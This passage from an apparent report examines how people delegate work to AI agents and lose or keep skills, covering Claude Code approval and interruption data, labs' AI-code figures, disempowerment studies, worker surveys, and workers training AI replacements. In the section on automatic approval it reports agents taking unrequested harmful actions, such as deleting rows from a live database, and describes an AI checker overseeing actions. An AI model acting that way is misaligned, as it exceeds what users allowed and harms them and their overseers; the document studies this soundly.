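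The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user took the work back, half of the time because they had enough help to continue alone and half because they wanted to do the next step themselves. The users who took the work back still had some ability to continue without the agent, at least for the next step.

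Interventions can also fall when oversight is good. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the agent may have needed less help. Because interventions can either rise or fall under good oversight, a change in their number can't establish that oversight is good.

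Human involvement also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. In software that other companies had built on Claude, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the overseer then depends on the agent to detect when a task exceeds its abilities.

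This evidence comes mainly from software, where developers can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. The lawyer's contract is one example.

### When automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code for permission at every step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI system now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Users can switch back. Later records of automatic approval will therefore be a weaker measure of trust, because users who have never changed their settings will count as having handed over the decision.

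By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had already written their own standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Users who were still asked for permission approved 97% of requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But approval fatigue clearly contributes, since 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted, and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The rejected plans suggest that people save their judgement for deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with data from about 400,000 sessions, in which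 people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so heavy delegation can be a sign of expertise.

Handing the approvals to a second AI may make the work safer. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company was promoting auto mode at the time, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection. If she hands over the approvals, she may lose a reason to follow the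 agent's steps, and with it some of the knowledge she needs to judge a plan.

Some companies already let agents work with nobody watching. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has staff review the code in the morning. If the agents produce more code than the staff can read, the staff could end up approving code they haven't read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to review less of the code or have AI review it.

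### The laboratories' own figures

The most striking figures about delegation come from AI developers and seem to contradict one another. Infobae took the figure in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) from a securities filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. OpenAI's figure is in the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), and Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

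| Company and period | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Who chose, directed and reviewed the work |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | How closely people supervised it |
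| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March | Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided, out of those that researchers gave them | Tasks that researchers kept for themselves |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | How large the human contribution was |

Figures as far apart as these could all describe the same week of work. In a hypothetical example, an engineer picks ten bugs and gives each to an agent, which writes all the code for the fixes. She has to redirect it on eight of them and accepts the other two as they are. AI has written 100% of the code, a human has steered 80% of the changes, and the agent has completed 20% of its tasks unaided. The agent arguably led none of the work, because she chose all of it.

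*Managing the Human Fallback* cites Google's chief executive for the claim that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. That is compatible with people steering or contributing to 88% of changes at Google's AI laboratory, though the two figures cover different parts of the company.

The share of AI-written code is the easiest of these to misread. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that presented an earlier figure for code merged in May as a share of Anthropic's engineers. The share of AI-written code is also a poor measure of productivity. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive, because it also makes low-value code easy to produce.

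OpenAI's 46% is closer to a measure of what people can safely leave unattended, but it averages very different tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If these were the only two kinds of task, a 46% average would mean that about 39% of them were checks. Raising that share to 60% would lift the average to 57% without any agent improving. Researchers also learn what agents are good at and sensibly delegate accordingly, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

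OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

Of the four figures in the table, the rise from under 1% to 26% is the most relevant to decision agency, because leading a piece of work involves choosing what comes next. It is also the hardest to verify, because Anthropic's models did the rating. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. That division may not last, given an internal Anthropic test described by The Next Web. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in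 November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

No company reports how well its engineers would do if the agents were unavailable. Outsiders can't easily find out, because evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, a problem raised in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

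### Handing over judgement in conversation

People can hand over a decision even when AI takes no action itself, by asking it what to think and following its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe on three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the risks that users will form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

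| What the conversation may distort | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Signs that it actually happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically outsources moral judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user outsources many decisions across her life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

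Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day, counting only those that involve beliefs. Milder cases are much more common in some areas. The share of conversations with at least moderate potential of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health care, and under 1% for software development.

The model's ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they depend on users returning to the same conversation to mention it.

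In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average for all three kinds. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were below average only when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. A user's satisfaction is therefore a bad guide to whether she should have delegated a decision, at least until she sees the consequences. However, the data cover only people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging answer to the same question.

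Mitchell and colleagues fear a loop in which developers train systems on careless approvals. Sharma and colleagues ran a relevant test on a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps to train an assistant. Using the model to select answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common on 360 prompts written to provoke them. Training on such preferences may not cause disempowering replies, but it doesn't eliminate them.

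The study is less informative about professional skill than its subject suggests, because its definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes most deskilling. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because she can still get where she wants to go. Similarly, the lawyer could lose her drafting skill and still count as fully empowered as long as her contracts did what she intended. She would count as disempowered once she could no longer tell whether they did. Low rates of disempowerment in technical conversations are therefore no evidence that programmers are keeping their skills.

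### Gradual disempowerment at work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society through many reasonable acts of delegation, without any AI seizing power. Economies and institutions serve human interests partly because they need human participation. As AI does more of the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes people out of the roles through which they steer these institutions and economies, and they become less able to keep them aligned with human values.

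In a workplace, the argument starts from employers' dependence on people who can refuse. A law firm that needs its lawyers can't easily ignore them when they object to an unfair clause. If one AI agent drafts the contract and another checks it, the firm can overrule the last lawyer who objects, or do without her. A competitor that keeps more humans involved will be slower and more expensive, so it may have to automate too, even if it values their judgement. Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could stop reflecting their values while they still hold the jobs.

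There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose control completely. People influence work they don't do, as clients, voters, shareholders and regulators. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, their owners can also tell them to preserve human control or to warn of its loss. This should reassure owners more than employees, since control would still have moved from employees to owners. Firms may also learn from failures like that of the accountants who lost their software, although such failures are rare and automation saves money every month. And if Autor and Thompson are right that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, some workers will become harder to overrule.

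The dispute depends largely on whether competition rewards firms for removing people even where their judgement is still needed. Usage records can't settle this. They show that developers quickly stop approving each step but still choose most of what gets done. That fits the early part of the argument, but the records would look the same if delegation went no further.

### Records that would tell delegation from surrender

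Today's published usage figures don't measure how many of an agent's mistakes people catch. Suppose two developers each approve 40% of sessions automatically and interrupt 9% of turns. Over 1,000 turns, each interrupts 90 times, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 20 turns. One developer stops 15 of these mistakes, while the other interrupts more or less at random and stops about two. Those figures would be identical for both. A company could tell the developers apart by planting harmless errors in a test environment, or by tracing later failures back to the turn where the developer could have stopped them.

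Movement back down the four steps would also help distinguish efficient delegation from surrender. A developer who delegates efficiently should return to closer checking when a task is unfamiliar or the agent has just failed. One who has surrendered would keep the same settings whatever happened, but unchanged settings might also mean that the developer had never opened the settings menu.

To find out whether a worker can take a task back, someone has to watch her do it. Outages make this possible, as they did with the customer support agents. A company could compare how long developers take to finish the interrupted task alone, how many errors they make, and how many wait for the AI agent to return. It would need similar measurements from before the developers began delegating, which the study of the accountants lacked. Waiting also doesn't necessarily mean a developer has lost the skill,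 since a skilled one may reasonably choose to wait if the agent will be back in ten minutes.

Claude Code creates another opportunity for comparison in normal use. If the automatic checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic could compare how these requests are handled by users who have had automatic approval on for months and by users who switched to it recently. The two groups would have to be doing similarly difficult work, and the comparison would test only whether they can still judge an agent's actions. Testing whether they could write the code themselves would require a session with the agent switched off.

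## Surveys and interviews on how workers see their skills and role

Logs record what a developer hands over to an agent, but researchers have to ask her whether she thinks she is getting worse at programming, learning from the agent's code or doing a different job altogether. Her answer matters even if she is wrong, because it affects what she practises and what she delegates next.

### Four ways a skill can change

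Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026), of Delft University of Technology, interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands for *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*. Consultants were the largest group, followed by academics, and 63% of participants had worked for five years or less. Participants needed access to generative AI but did not have to use it. The researchers sorted the interview responses into four outcomes.

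| Outcome | Meaning | What one participant described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Gaining or strengthening a skill | Picking up words from AI's writing |
| Maintenance | Noticing little or no change | Assuming that AI's answer is wrong and always checking it |
| Erosion | Becoming less able to do a task without AI | Getting lazier about writing creatively to people |
| Revaluation | Coming to see a skill as more or less important | Needing good prompts more than detailed knowledge of a programming language |

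One person can report several of these at once. The analyst who picked up words from AI's writing also used ChatGPT out of habit, sometimes wondering why, and had to work things out alone when its answers broke a model. A person can also report both erosion and revaluation of the same skill, because revaluation concerns what the skill is worth. One participant didn't mind getting worse at some things, just as people don't mind if their handwriting deteriorates.

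"Maintenance" covers two different situations. About 40% of participants said they had protected their skills by using AI rarely or deliberately checking its output. Others' skills stayed the same because they missed a chance to improve. One let AI write in an unfamiliar style and learned nothing about the style. Another got fewer corrections from colleagues because the AI-assisted drafts were better. Missing such chances does little harm to a senior lawyer, but a junior who doesn't improve for three years is a case of never-skilling.

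About 70% of participants described situations in which AI had barely changed their competence, while about 80% thought it could harm professional skills over time. Few thought they already depended on AI too much. People may find it easier to see this danger in general than in themselves.

### From doing to checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. The researchers asked whether they had thought critically about each task, and whether six kinds of thinking, such as analysing and evaluating, had taken more or less effort than without AI.

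Workers mostly reported that their work took less effort with AI, and that a larger share of that effort went into overseeing it. They spent less effort finding information but more verifying it. Drafting became easier, but they still had to adapt the draft to its purpose. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so these findings rely on workers' own comparisons with how they would have worked without AI.

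People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more critical thinking, and also found that evaluating and applying the AI's answers took more effort. A lawyer who knows how liability clauses go wrong has more to check in a draft, so she may find reviewing it harder than a trainee does.

These are correlations, and workers may sensibly trust AI most on tasks where its output needs little checking. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have thought hard before deciding not to change it. Participants named several obstacles to critical thinking, including time pressure and the difficulty of improving an answer in an unfamiliar field. An employer can allow more time, but telling people to check carefully doesn't give them the knowledge to improve the answer.

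Workers can put less effort into each task without putting in less effort overall. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. Workers who saw AI as a complement to their work had put in more effort since it arrived, but those who saw it as a substitute had not. The researchers attribute the increase to AI taking over the easier tasks, which leaves people more time for the harder ones. Autor and Thompson think automation can make expertise more valuable in the same way.

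The survey can't show that seeing AI as a complement makes people work harder. Ambitious workers may be more inclined to see it that way, or people with varied jobs may have more hard tasks to move on to. Most respondents in every age group said they spent more time learning than before ChatGPT. A majority agreed that doing routine tasks helps juniors build the skills for advanced work, and AI is likely to take over those routine tasks first.

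### Engineers at an AI company

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others light checking. The study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, also had coarse answer options. The lowest option for how much work people expected to be able to fully delegate a year later was 0–20%, so those who expected to delegate nothing had to give the same answer as those who expected to delegate a fifth.

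Engineers tended to delegate work that was dull, unimportant or easy to check, and to keep design and strategy for themselves. Many expected this division of work to change. One compared the change to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, and eventually for the daily commute.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Delegating that work doesn't reduce their practice, because nobody would have done it by hand. Some of it was in areas new to them. For example, engineers who normally work on servers built user interfaces.

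Engineers who worried about their skills were mainly worried about losing a deep understanding of their systems. An engineer who tracks down a bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works along the way. Claude can take her straight to the bug without that reading. Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by overusing it. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to software. One engineer was more worried about supervising AI safely than about being able to work without it.

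Other engineers were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they would come back if needed. Another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. That may well be right, but fading skills would still matter if people need to be able to write code to supervise it. Some engineers occasionally do tasks themselves that they know Claude could handle, to maintain their skills.

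Many engineers also now take their questions to Claude first. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude, although about half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often but believed they got better answers and learned faster. Like the Dutch professional who received fewer corrections, these juniors have less contact with people who could notice what they don't understand.

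The respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company that sells Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Anthropic's logs support their account of delegation. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from about 10 actions to 21, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The logs don't show whether what engineers said about their skills was accurate. The models have improved greatly since then, so the delegation figures are out of date.

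The closest thing to a follow-up is a survey by Anthropic (2026) of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records. Those who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and felt that their skills were gaining value. In the Delft researchers' terms, this is revaluation rather than development, because a skill can become more valuable while its owner gets worse at it. The optimism may also reflect differences in who delegates. For example, people whose jobs already benefit from AI may delegate more. Early-career workers reported that AI could do the largest share of their work and worried most about losing their jobs.

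### Confidence in checking

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Each time, participants rated their general ability to check answers and attempted the same four mathematics problems. The hardest problem was to maximise profit under several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT, so their scores don't measure unaided performance.

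| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Felt able to check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Felt able to check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| Thought their answer to the hardest problem was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Thought they could prove that answer correct | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| Solved the hardest problem | 50% | 47% | 48% |
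| Correct answers across all four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |

The paper interprets the falling confidence as a sign that checking answers has replaced producing them as the main difficulty. But confidence fell only on the questions about checking complex problems in general. On the questions about the problem in front of them, people became more confident that they could prove their answer.

The changes may also come from differences in who took part. At least 15 people joined after the first survey and at least 13 left before the third, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Even without this turnover, the fall from 86% to 68% would be weak evidence, because those percentages represent about 18 of 21 people in the first survey and 15 of 22 in the third.

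The overconfidence is more convincing, though smaller than it looks. The 94% who were confident in the third survey were apparently 15 of the 16 people who answered that question, which was meant for those who had used ChatGPT. The 48% who solved the problem were 11 of all 23 participants. Since only 11 people solved it, at least four of the 15 confident people were wrong. One of the paper's summary tables lists the share who solved the problem as 13%, but the paper's count of 11 out of 23 gives 48%.

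### Risks imagined by a language model

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each task, they prompted a language model, GPT-4o mini, to describe up to five things that could go wrong if an AI agent were involved. They instructed it to consider the technology, its users and the wider consequences. The model generated 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the AI assisted or replaced a worker.

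In 1,420 of the scenarios (17.0%), workers lost the ability to make decisions or oversee the agent, typically because they stopped questioning and checking its work. These scenarios made up most of a larger category, the erosion of workers' capabilities, which accounted for 21.3% of all scenarios.

The 17.0% is a share of the scenarios the model wrote, not a rate of harm. The model could have attached a warning about over-reliance to all 2,078 tasks even if no worker had ever stopped checking. Each task also counts equally, whether a million people do it every day or a few people do it once a year. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the figures as frequencies and say the results may depend on the choice of tasks, instructions and model.

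As a check on the scenarios, 45 workers from ten occupations each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own occupation. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5. The workers rated only about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total, and a plausible event can still be rare. A second AI model rated all the scenarios and gave a higher average of 4.81.

Of the scenarios about eroding capabilities, 97% involved AI that assists a worker. This is nearly true by definition, because when AI does a task alone, there is no worker to become careless. The list of scenarios is more useful as a set of things to look for. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record a gradual loss of skill, since nothing visible happens on any particular day.

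### Where self-reports and measurements part ways

People can say whether their work feels like their own, and AI can make them less likely to feel that it does. But they may not know what they could still do without AI. The accountants didn't notice they had lost skills until the software was gone, whereas some radiation planners thought they had noticed their own loss of skill within months.

People can also mistake AI's help for their own skill. Anthropic cites a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. A lawyer could similarly credit her own skill for an error-free contract when the tool wrote the clauses she used to get wrong.

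Self-reports can also exaggerate the loss of skill. Suppose the lawyer once took a day to draft a contract and now takes an hour with AI. If the tool breaks down and she needs a day again, she may feel slow and out of practice even though her skill hasn't changed. Her confidence might also fall because she now judges her ability more realistically, which would have been an improvement for the overconfident participants in the German study.

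Survey and experimental findings are most consistent on trust. Lee and colleagues found that greater confidence in AI was linked to less critical thinking. This fits the earlier puzzle and coding experiments, in which people stayed confident despite the AI's errors. Asking people how carefully they check is therefore useful, but their confidence in the result is a weak indicator of whether it is right.

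The studies agree less on whether skill declines. Most of the Dutch professionals expected AI to harm skills over time. The trial of patent lawyers found a skill gain among seniors, but three months may be too short to reveal such harm.

The evidence on juniors conflicts in the opposite direction. The senior engineer at Anthropic thought juniors learned faster with Claude, but the programmers in the company's own trial, who were mostly junior, learned less with AI. Both could be right, since the trial suggested that the loss depends on what people ask the AI to do. Senior engineers hear less about what juniors ask it to do once juniors stop bringing them questions.

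## Cases in which workers trained or checked their possible replacements

Surveys record what workers expect AI to do to their jobs, but a few documented cases show what an employer or client took from its workers, what it told them and what happened to them afterwards.

These cases are a biased sample. Journalists learn about a data programme when employees are angry enough to leak memos about it, and platforms that sell expertise publish pay figures that help them recruit. A firm would seldom make the news if it trained a system on its staff's corrections and kept everybody employed, or if it quietly stopped hiring juniors.

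### Meta records its employees' clicks

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters that the software would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and occasionally capture the screen. Meta wanted to train AI agents on tasks they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

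Employees could not refuse to be recorded. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the reply of Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, to someone who asked: "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The software could also observe Gmail, so Bosworth suggested that people with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. He had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. There were no reports of payment for the recordings beyond ordinary salaries.

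According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta, which was cutting jobs at the time, would use the data to build systems that could replace them. The dates below come mainly from Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which compiled them from press reports.

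| Date in 2026 | The recordings | Jobs at Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April | Meta starts the programme | |
| 23 April | | Meta announces that it will cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce |
| 20 May | More than 1,000 employees have signed a petition against the programme | The layoffs begin |
| Early June | Meta lets employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption | |
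| 22 June | Meta suspends the programme after a data leak | |
| 11 September | The programme is still suspended, and the petition has more than 1,800 signatures | |

Meta announced the layoffs two days after it started recording, so it can't have used the recordings to train replacements for the people who lost their jobs in May. Platformer reported that Meta presented the cuts as a push for efficiency while it planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Meta may therefore have cut some jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not AI could do the work.

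The petition led to pauses and exemptions, which *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) described in June as a retreat after weeks of pushback. Meta stopped the recording altogether only when an engineer found that employees across the company could see the data. According to Outlook Business, Meta had discovered the problem on 18 June and issued a fix within four hours, but the fix failed. The company said it had no sign that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

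Meta has since indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data it had already collected. A Meta vice president said in June that the company had enough data to judge the tool's long-term value, so it may have had less to lose from a suspension than the petitioners hoped.

An individual exemption gives an employee some privacy but very little bargaining power. People use dropdown menus in much the same way, so Meta could do without any one employee's data. Even the 1,800 petitioners were only about 2% of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs. In the economic models, collective data ownership is meant to solve this problem, but Meta's employees had no agreed right to withhold data, individually or collectively.

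### Meta's reassigned engineers

Clicks on menus contain little professional expertise. Meta also tried to get that expertise directly by moving thousands of its engineers into a new unit called Applied AI. The State of AI describes their work as writing coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. Most learned of the move from an unexpected email and had to join the unit or leave the company.

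One new AI engineering team at Meta had around 2,000 people in May, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Four employees said the team would use data from the recording programme to build AI tools. Anyone who joined would be safe from the May layoffs, so training the company's AI protected these engineers' jobs, at least for the moment, while 8,000 colleagues lost theirs.

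They lost much of their decision agency in return, as Meta's engineers had usually chosen their own teams. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* puts the unit at about 6,500 people and cites an estimate that one in five or six Meta engineers may have been labelling data full time. One employee said, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden." Bosworth himself called the reorganisation "atrocious".

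About six weeks after the transfers, Meta told the engineers in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help train the models. This gave the engineers back a choice that the petitioners had only partly won. Experienced engineers can find other jobs. They can also do careless work if they resent the task, and a company that needs difficult coding problems can't get them by recording someone who has stopped trying. Either fact might explain why the engineers did better than the petitioners, though Meta's stated reason was flexibility.

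The company had planned for AI to replace some of its staff. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Meta considered shrinking many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers, assuming AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. A second round of cuts would have followed in November, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called off planning for it the night before the May layoffs. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, attributes this to AI that wasn't good enough, though employees were also in open revolt by then.

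Zuckerberg later promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The promise covers only that year, so the outcome for the engineers is still unknown. Their case does show that an employer can intend to replace people, have them train the models, and still find that it needs them.

### Professionals hired to write and grade training data

Other workers knowingly train AI for a fee. Their largest employers are intermediaries such as Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells the material they produce to AI developers. Models can improve at coding by trial and error because a program can check automatically whether code runs. No comparable test exists for financial analyses or contracts, so developers pay experts to write tests for them.

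The test is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. A lawyer might write thirty items, including that a liability cap must not apply to leaks of customer records and that this exception must also cover the supplier's subcontractors. A model can then draft the contract thousands of times and learn from its scores. To write the rubric, the lawyer has to put into words what she would otherwise notice only when she saw a bad draft. She is only codifying what she knows, not producing a contract for a client.

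Developers use the same kind of material to test finished models. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), 256 experts from Mercor's marketplace built a test for AI agents. The experts had 12.9 years of experience on average and included former management consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. They invented projects, wrote the tasks and rubrics, and checked one another's work. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch and found a minor fault in about a tenth of them.

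The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes the experience of Katya, who asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. She had moved from journalism into content marketing and lost that work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and an AI interviewed her for Mercor. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

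Katya joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and rubrics. Each task took hours. The managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for, so she could not consent to any particular use of her work. She liked the work and thought the pay was good. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. She accepted the next offer, which came on a Sunday evening with a training session 45 minutes after signing.

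Advertised pay varies widely. The highest rate below comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the others come from Token Runner's compilation.

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating Google's AI through a contractor | $18 to $22 | Press report, 2025 |
| Rating Google's AI as a direct hire | $28 to $32 | Press report, 2025 |
| Finance work for Mercor | $60 to $180 | Company listing, 2026 |
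| Machine-learning work for Mercor | $70 to $120 | Company listing, 2026 |
| Legal work by attorneys | Up to $400 | Recruiters' advertisements, 2026 |

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when projects can end suddenly. Mercor says that it pays out more than $2 million a day and that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That averages roughly $470 per person per week, or about ten hours of work at $45 an hour and little more than one hour at $400. The figures come from different months and a few people may earn most of the money, but this looks like a side job for the average participant.

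AI work can pay well as a side job. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses records from micro1, another platform, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. In all four fields, they earned more per hour from AI work than they reported earning in their main jobs. This is the clearest evidence that people can gain by selling their expertise to AI developers. Some of the difference must reflect who signs up, since professionals whose main jobs pay better have little reason to do so. The comparison also leaves out sick pay, pensions and the hours people spend waiting for a project.

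Demand for a particular kind of expert can end suddenly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI emailed its AI tutors to say that it no longer needed most of the generalists and would hire more specialists. At least 500 people lost their jobs. This fits the Codifier's Curse, in which experts earn a premium only for what the AI can't yet do. But xAI described the change as a shift in focus and did not claim that its models had learned the generalists' work, so the company may equally have changed its mind about which expertise to pay for.

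### How the data firms describe the future of expertise

Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied what the sellers of expert data expect to happen to experts. Their paper won an award at CHIWORK 2026, a conference on computing and work. According to Rutgers, where Wolfe teaches, they read posts on X by five data annotation firms and their chief executives, then analysed 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. They grouped the statements by whether they were about the expertise of AI, people or institutions, and drew three themes from each group.

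Their main worry is "cheap" expertise, meaning knowledge or ability that AI can reproduce at low cost. Wolfe argues that for generations, building expertise has come with the promise of a comfortable middle-class life for people without other advantages. If a company can buy the expertise separately from the expert, that promise weakens, even if the knowledge becomes more widely available. Dangol thinks the future these firms describe resembles the precarious work that lower-paid people already do through apps.

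The study is about what executives hope for and advertise, and it did not follow any workers. Podcasts are also a questionable source of forecasts, because an executive who needs to recruit lawyers has a reason to say that human experts will matter for years, and also a reason to tell AI developers that his data will capture what those lawyers know. The study does show how openly the people building this market discuss expertise as something to collect and sell.

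Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told *60 Minutes* that human work is changing and that this is natural. The economist Daron Acemoglu replied on the same programme that there are few jobs training AI compared with the number of people AI will replace. If automation succeeds, his comparison is hard to dispute, since nobody would pay more for training data than it saved in labour. But we can't infer from it how much automation will succeed, or whether the experts now paid to train AI will be among those replaced.

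### Translators who corrected the machine

A lawyer who corrects AI drafts at her own firm produces training data as a by-product of her normal job, unlike an engineer required to label data or a freelancer who sells rubrics. Translators have been in this position longer than most other professionals.

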